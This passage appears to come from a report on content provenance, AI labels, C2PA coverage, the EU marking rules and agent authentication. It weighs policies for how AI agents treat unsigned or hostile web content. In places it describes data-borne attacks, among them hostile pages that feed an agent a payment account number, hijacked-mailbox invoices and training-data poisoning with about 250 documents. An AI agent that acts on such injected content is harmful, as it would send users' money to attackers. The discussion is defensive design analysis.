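d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of true claims that the person accepts, and F is the share of false claims they accept. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A person who accepts true and false claims equally often has a d′ of zero.

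Average sensitivity was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For someone with no general tendency to believe or doubt claims, those values correspond to about 59% and 58% correct answers. The difference was barely statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that labels do harm overall, but it counts against the idea that labels make people think harder about whether claims are true.

Participants were also more likely to believe a false claim when the AI-generated image beside it was wrongly left unlabelled. An attacker who removes the marker that triggers a label may therefore gain some credibility as well as avoid the warning. Even so, 75.7% of the participants who had seen labels wanted them on real social media sites.

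The researchers couldn't find enough real posts that paired a true claim with a realistic AI-generated image, so for the experiment they rewrote the captions of false posts to make them true. People may stop treating AI-generated images as a warning sign if honest publishers use them more often.

### Showing the evidence for a claim

AI labels show how an image or text was made, and provenance labels show where it came from. A third option is to show what supports its claims. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 81 participants, who each read three short texts, about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing, and rated them from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some texts were accurate, and others were well-written inventions, such as an account of silk production under a nonexistent "Hua Dynasty".

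One text had no label and another had a "Made with AI" banner. The third had a panel that listed sources and showed how many of the text's claims they supported, for example "5 / 5".

| Display | Average rating of false texts | Average rating of true texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| AI banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| Evidence panel | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 |

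Without a label, participants could not reliably tell true texts from false ones. The evidence panel made by far the largest difference, but the researchers had set it to give true texts full marks and false texts none, so a participant who copied it would have made no mistakes. The experiment therefore shows that people will follow a clear signal about evidence, and Zhang and colleagues rightly call the result an upper limit on how well the panel could work.

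The comparison between displays is also imperfect because the topics were not evenly distributed. For example, the false texts shown with the panel were all about matcha, while those shown with the AI banner were all about quantum computing. The experiment provides no direct evidence of the "transparency penalty" that the researchers say the panel reverses, in which AI labels make people distrust accurate text. True texts scored higher with the banner than with no label.

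A working panel would need software to judge the evidence. Zhang and colleagues built a version that splits a text into claims and searches the web for each one. It then calculates a score between 0 and 1:

D = (1 − P) × tanh(⅕ × Σ sᵢ^1.2)

Here sᵢ is the support for claim i. Each source adds to it according to the website's assumed reputation and how well the search result matches important words in the claim. Government sites, universities, Wikipedia and major news organisations get a reputation of 1, most other sites 0.5, and sites such as Reddit 0.1. Tanh keeps the total below 1. To calculate P, the software has a language model answer the same question five times and measures how often the answers contradict one another.

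The test of the score used 200 answers from a language model, 41 of which another model had judged to be false. In a random pair of one true and one false answer, the true one would have the higher score 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The web evidence alone did slightly worse than chance, at 47.0%, and the check for contradictions did best, at 60.1%. That check seemed much more useful for questions about recent events, but that part of the test contained only three false answers.

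The weak result from web evidence is unsurprising, because popular misconceptions appear on many websites. Software that counts sources can therefore make much the same mistake as a model that accepts a table because it is repeated. Websites may also copy one another, so verifying each one's name wouldn't make them independent.

Another weakness of the formula is that it adds up the support for all the claims without dividing by the number of claims. If each claim has three perfect sources and P is zero, a text with one claim scores 0.63 and a text with two scores 0.90, although each claim has equally good evidence. Zhang and colleagues found higher scores for questions about established facts than for those about recent events, and interpret this as a sign that the score reflects how settled the knowledge is. But the answers about established facts were also almost twice as long on average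 and contained more claims, which may explain some of the difference.

### From readers to people who supervise agents

Participants in these experiments judged news, social media posts or short texts. A person who supervises an AI agent has to decide whether to let it make a payment, send a file or rely on a document. Some differences favour the supervisor, who may have training, access to past records and time to make a phone call. Other differences put the supervisor at a disadvantage. Half the claims in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey were false, and participants knew that their task was to find the false ones, whereas a supervisor may approve hundreds of legitimate requests before meeting an attack.

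We can therefore infer little about supervisors from the sizes of these effects. We can't convert a half-point rise in trust in a newspaper into a number of fraudulent payments. The misunderstandings seem more likely to carry over to supervisors, because they concern the meaning of a label rather than the subject of the post. If 44% of readers think a label on a photograph rates the whole article, some supervisors will probably think a "verified" mark beside a sender's name covers the contents of the message.

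When the invoice comes from Alice's hijacked mailbox, an approval screen that shows "Verified: Alice" is accurate about the mailbox, but it may lead the supervisor to approve payment to the attacker's bank account. A better screen would show that the message came from Alice's usual address and, separately, that the bank account number differs from the one on her last invoice. The second notice gives the supervisor evidence about the payment itself, much as Zhang and colleagues' panel gave readers evidence about a text. The supervisor would still have to call Alice to find out whether she had changed banks.

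## How should a system treat unsigned content and unknown signers?

A supervisor can compare Alice's new invoice with her last one because the user has paid her before, but an AI system has no such history with most of the sources it reads. Nearly all of their content is also unsigned, so the system's designer has to decide in advance how the system should treat it.

### Policies for missing and unfamiliar signatures

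For unsigned content, there are four main options:

- Reject it. This suits a closed system, such as a payroll agent that takes data from five departments, where every honest sender can sign.
- Read it but bar it from influencing actions. An unsigned page can inform an answer, but it can't supply the account number for a payment. ROPE treats untrusted sources in roughly this way.
- Give it less weight. When sources disagree, the unsigned ones count for less.
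- Ignore provenance and rely on other defences, such as the model's own resistance to injected commands.

Weighting is difficult to do well. Somebody has to choose the weights, and ordinary software has to apply them, because language models tend to favour a repeated claim over one from a better source.

Whatever the general policy, a missing signature matters more when the sender normally signs. If Alice has signed every invoice for two years, the system should stop payment on an unsigned one.

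The same four options apply to a valid signature from an unknown signer, which a C2PA checker would report as valid but not trusted. Accepting every valid signature is the riskiest option because anyone can make a certificate. A sensible default is to give the signer's page no more authority than an unsigned one, but to remember the key so that its owner can build a track record.

### A thousand pages about printers

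Suppose a search index has 1,000 pages about printers, of which 990 are honest and 10 are hostile. Of these, 96 honest pages and 4 hostile ones are signed. Accepting only signed pages would discard 894 honest pages and 6 hostile ones, raising the hostile share from 1% to 4%.

The reason is that the attackers in this example sign 40% of their pages and honest publishers sign only 9.7%:

hostile-to-honest ratio among signed pages = ratio among all pages × (share of hostile pages signed ÷ share of honest pages signed)

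This gives (10 ÷ 990) × (0.40 ÷ 0.097), or odds of about 4 to 96 that a signed page is hostile. If honest publishers signed 396 of their pages and nothing else changed, the hostile share would be 1%, the same as with no filter. If they signed 891, it would fall to about 0.4%, and the rule would discard only 99 honest pages. A signed-only rule can therefore be harmful while few honest publishers sign and useful once most do.

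A list of trusted signers changes the result. Suppose its maintainers have vetted the publishers of 60 of the honest signed pages and have not approved any hostile ones. The table compares the policies, including two that count some pages as a fifth of a page:

| Policy | Honest pages read | Hostile pages read | Hostile share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore provenance | 990 | 10 | 1.0% |
| Accept only signed pages | 96 | 4 | 4.0% |
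| Accept only listed signers | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| The same, but the list includes one hostile page | 60 | 1 | 1.6% |
| Count each unsigned page as a fifth | 990 | 10 | 1.9% of the total weight |
| Count each page without a listed signer as a fifth | 990 | 10 | 0.8% of the total weight |
| Read everything, but let only listed signers influence actions | 990 | 10 | 1.0% of pages read, 0% of those that can influence actions |

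A strict list keeps out every hostile page, but it also excludes 930 honest ones, including 36 that their publishers had signed. If signing doesn't help newcomers get read, many will stop doing it. A single mistake in the list also raises the hostile share above what it was without any filter.

The share of hostile pages matters more for an agent that opens one page at random, since it is four times as likely to open a hostile one under the signed-only rule. The number may matter more in training data, because Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor needed about 250 poisoned documents however large the dataset was. Reducing the hostile pages from ten to four would then help even though their share rises, but the developer would lose 90% of the honest text.

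The last policy in the table seems best for most agents. It lets the agent read all 990 honest pages and prevents the ten hostile ones from supplying an account number. But the hostile pages can still distort an answer, and the agent will refuse some legitimate tasks because the detail it needs appears only on an unlisted page.

### How much content carries provenance data

Real coverage is even lower than in the example, at least for news photographs. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news media, checks a sample every month. In the 1 November 2026 check, IPTC's *Metawatch* found C2PA data in 0.54% (about 40) of 7,350 images from 477 news sites in 122 countries.

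IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that the July run found only 15 signed images among 6,845, four of them on IPTC's own website. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, presumably because its image generator made them. A system that accepted only signed news images would therefore have collected a set that was perhaps 40% AI-generated. Two of the 15 failed validation, one because its certificate had expired and the other because the file had been changed after signing. IPTC notes that such changes typically come from delivery networks that re-encode images, so a failed check is weak evidence of an attack.

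More devices now sign what they record. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* cites Google's Pixel 10 phone and a professional Sony video camera. But the signatures often don't survive publication. *C2PA Investigations* (2025), a blog post by a self-described fan of the standard, reports that it was hard to find a signed photograph online because publishing software and social media routinely strip the metadata. Platforms also have a privacy reason to strip it, since it can reveal where someone took a picture.

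AI image generators do better than news sites, but most of those tested did not mark their images. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, examined 50 widely used generators. They asked each for a picture of a PhD student and a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's, then checked the files, the documentation and any available code. They found machine-readable marks in 19 systems (38%). Twelve used metadata (only five of them C2PA), and eight used an invisible watermark. Marks were common among companies that run their own models (eight out of ten) but rare among apps built on other companies' models.

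Nine of the 50 systems put a visible label on the image, but five of those let users avoid it, for instance by paying. The paper gives the share as 18% in one place and 8% in another, probably because the lower figure leaves out those five. Nemecek and colleagues cite the 18% as the share that used C2PA-style standards, but the audit's figure for C2PA was 10%.

More recent audits tested whether social media platforms pass the marks on to readers. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, published in March 2026, a journalist posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105. Indicator found correct labels on 169 of 516 posts in its first audit, in October 2025.

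Incompatible formats are part of the problem. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Google put their disclosure in a C2PA manifest, while Meta puts it in an ordinary metadata field. Apparently, LinkedIn reads only the manifest and Instagram reads only the field. Pinterest reads both but missed Google's more complex manifests.

Content may be unsigned because a platform removed its provenance marker. The Washington Post uploaded an AI video to eight platforms, and all eight removed the marker, according to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database. For now, a system that treats a missing marker as suspicious will mostly penalise people for the software that handled their files.

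### The EU's marking rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act should increase the amount of marked content, because it requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output in a machine-readable form. Anyone who uses such a system professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is AI-generated. They must do the same for AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Rijsbosch and colleagues give the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

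The rules took effect on 2 August 2026, the date of Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU* (2026). Providers already on the market probably had until 2 December. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, described a proposal for this extension in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that has since become law. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) cites the package as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. A short news item dated 2 December, BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today*, is consistent with the extension but doesn't distinguish between old and new systems.

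A voluntary code of practice published in June explains how companies can comply. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Publishes Final Code Of Practice* (2026), it asks providers to use at least two layers of marking where necessary, such as metadata and a watermark, because no single technique is reliable enough. National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union* reports that one layer is enough for free-form text that can't carry metadata, and that the marks must be interoperable by 2 February 2027.

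Providers who sign the code also have to offer free detection tools. In *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency*, CEPIC says it expects these tools to let outside software check files that have lost their metadata. In August, Indicator could find detectors for only six of thirteen companies, and fooled all but one of them. *Media Integrity and Authentication* recommends raising legal expectations gradually as the techniques improve, which seems wise given Indicator's results.

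Even full compliance would do little to stop data-borne attacks. The rules require marks for AI involvement, and the code makes information about a file's provenance optional. An attacker who writes a hostile page by hand has no duty to mark it, and one who runs an openly available model at home can leave the mark off. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan et al., 2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of US news articles. An agent that distrusted marked text could therefore reject an honest article and accept the attacker's unmarked page.

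### Who controls the lists

C2PA maintains the default trust list for content. Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up*, a report on an IPTC conference, says that only products that have passed C2PA's conformance programme can now produce signatures that validate as trusted. An independent developer's camera app would therefore need C2PA's approval to be trusted by default. IPTC runs a separate list of news publishers. According to its *Media Provenance*, IPTC verifies the publishers' identities but makes no claim about whether their reports are true.

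Web Bot Auth has no central register of agents, since each operator publishes its keys on its own website. Websites still have to decide which operators to admit. Large ones can do this themselves, but small ones will probably leave it to the companies that filter their traffic. A few such companies could then decide which agents can use much of the web.

Some governments want a more central role in identifying agents. China has announced a "closed-loop system" that would manage the identities of all AI agents under one framework, along with its first national standard for connecting agents, according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*. Estonia also plans to give agents digital identities. A national register could make it easier to find a responsible person after a fraud, and could also let a government exclude an agent from every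 participating service at once.

### Accountability and exclusion

The strongest case for identifying agents is that the present system is unfair to small operators. Nottingham (2026), in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, explains that an operator that rents its IP addresses loses its reputation with websites whenever it changes addresses, and that websites may block it because of what another customer did from the same address. A signing key would let the operator keep its reputation. The key would also let websites check whether a bot follows their rules, which Nottingham lists as an uncontroversial use.

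Using signatures to decide which bots to let in is controversial. If signatures become common, websites may start to demand them from every bot, which would make it harder to launch a new one. Nottingham also reports that some people think websites need better ways to refuse a flood of AI traffic. Others worry about users who depend on accessibility tools or their own agents, and about bots that help keep powerful websites in check. Nottingham takes no side, and notes that some bots are more powerful than the sites they visit.

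The IETF group developing Web Bot Auth recognised this danger early. Its *DRAFT Charter* called for particular attention to barriers facing new bots and sites, and for a design that would not create "choke points" around identity. The approved charter, IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, replaces this wording with a commitment to avoid "architectural bottlenecks" and address the effects on the openness of the web. This is vaguer, because a design can have no technical bottleneck and still leave newcomers dependent on a few companies' approval.

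The charter also excludes tracking or assigning reputation to particular bots, so the IETF leaves others to judge bots by rules they choose. After the group's first meeting, its members had no clear view of the scope of their work, according to the IETF slides *WebBotAuth Charter*.

For content, the main objection is privacy. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a review based on research up to mid-2025, notes that manifests can contain a creator's identity and location. C2PA tells developers to let creators opt in, but the World Privacy Forum warns that products may override this. It also quotes C2PA's own harms assessment, which acknowledges that governments might misuse the system and that it could contribute to suppressing speech.

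The review also notes that a missing manifest can count against content, which makes opting in less voluntary. A photographer who documents police violence under a repressive government has good reason to leave out her name and location. If AI systems ignore unsigned pictures, she has to choose between her safety and her audience. A publisher could verify her privately and sign the picture in its own name, but she would have to find one willing to do so.

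The treatment of unknown sources matters more as AI systems select more of what people see. Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research imagine agents that act as archivists and determine which knowledge remains accessible. If such agents all used the same trust list, a source missing from it could become almost impossible to find. The researchers would base trust in an agent on its competence, its good reasoning habits and whether others can test its claims, with provenance systems as support. Their paper proposes principles but doesn't test whether agents built on them would treat unknown sources fairly.

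### Earning a reputation

A system can extend trust to new signers gradually. For example, it might read a new signer's pages from the start but wait until it has independently confirmed 20 of the signer's claims before letting the pages influence low-risk actions. An honest site would publish those claims anyway, but an attacker who loses each name after one attack would have to publish 20 more true claims before the next. A patient attacker could still do this, so payments should need a separate check.

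Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a way for agents to prove that somebody has vetted them without revealing who they are. For Errand's shopping assistant, it would work like this:

1. Errand registers with an "anchor", an organisation that vets bots under a published policy. The policy might require a registered company, a domain name or a payment of $100.
2. The anchor gives the agent a signed endorsement.
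3. On its first visit to the toner shop, the agent sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation which shows that it holds a valid endorsement without revealing which one. The proof also lets the shop detect whether the agent has already used that endorsement there in the current period.
4. The shop, or a service acting for it, issues a credential with a limited number of uses, which the agent presents with later requests.

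The shop learns that the anchor approved its visitor, but not that the visitor came from Errand, and it can't use the credential to link one visit to another. The shop can still limit the number of requests. A hostile site would also find it harder to tailor a page to Errand's agent, although an IP address or browser fingerprint might identify the agent.

In return, the shop loses the ability to block only Errand, audit its behaviour or build a record of it. An attacker could also collect many credentials if registration were cheap. Rescorla and Barnes present these limits as a deliberate trade-off, and they warn that the design has not yet had significant security analysis. The design seems better suited to reading public pages than to buying toner, because the shop needs to know who is responsible for a disputed order.

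The proposal also moves the gatekeeping to the anchor, which now decides which bots are acceptable. Rescorla and Barnes would like bots to need only a few credentials, which is easiest if there are only a few anchors. But with fewer anchors, a refusal from any one of them harms a newcomer more.
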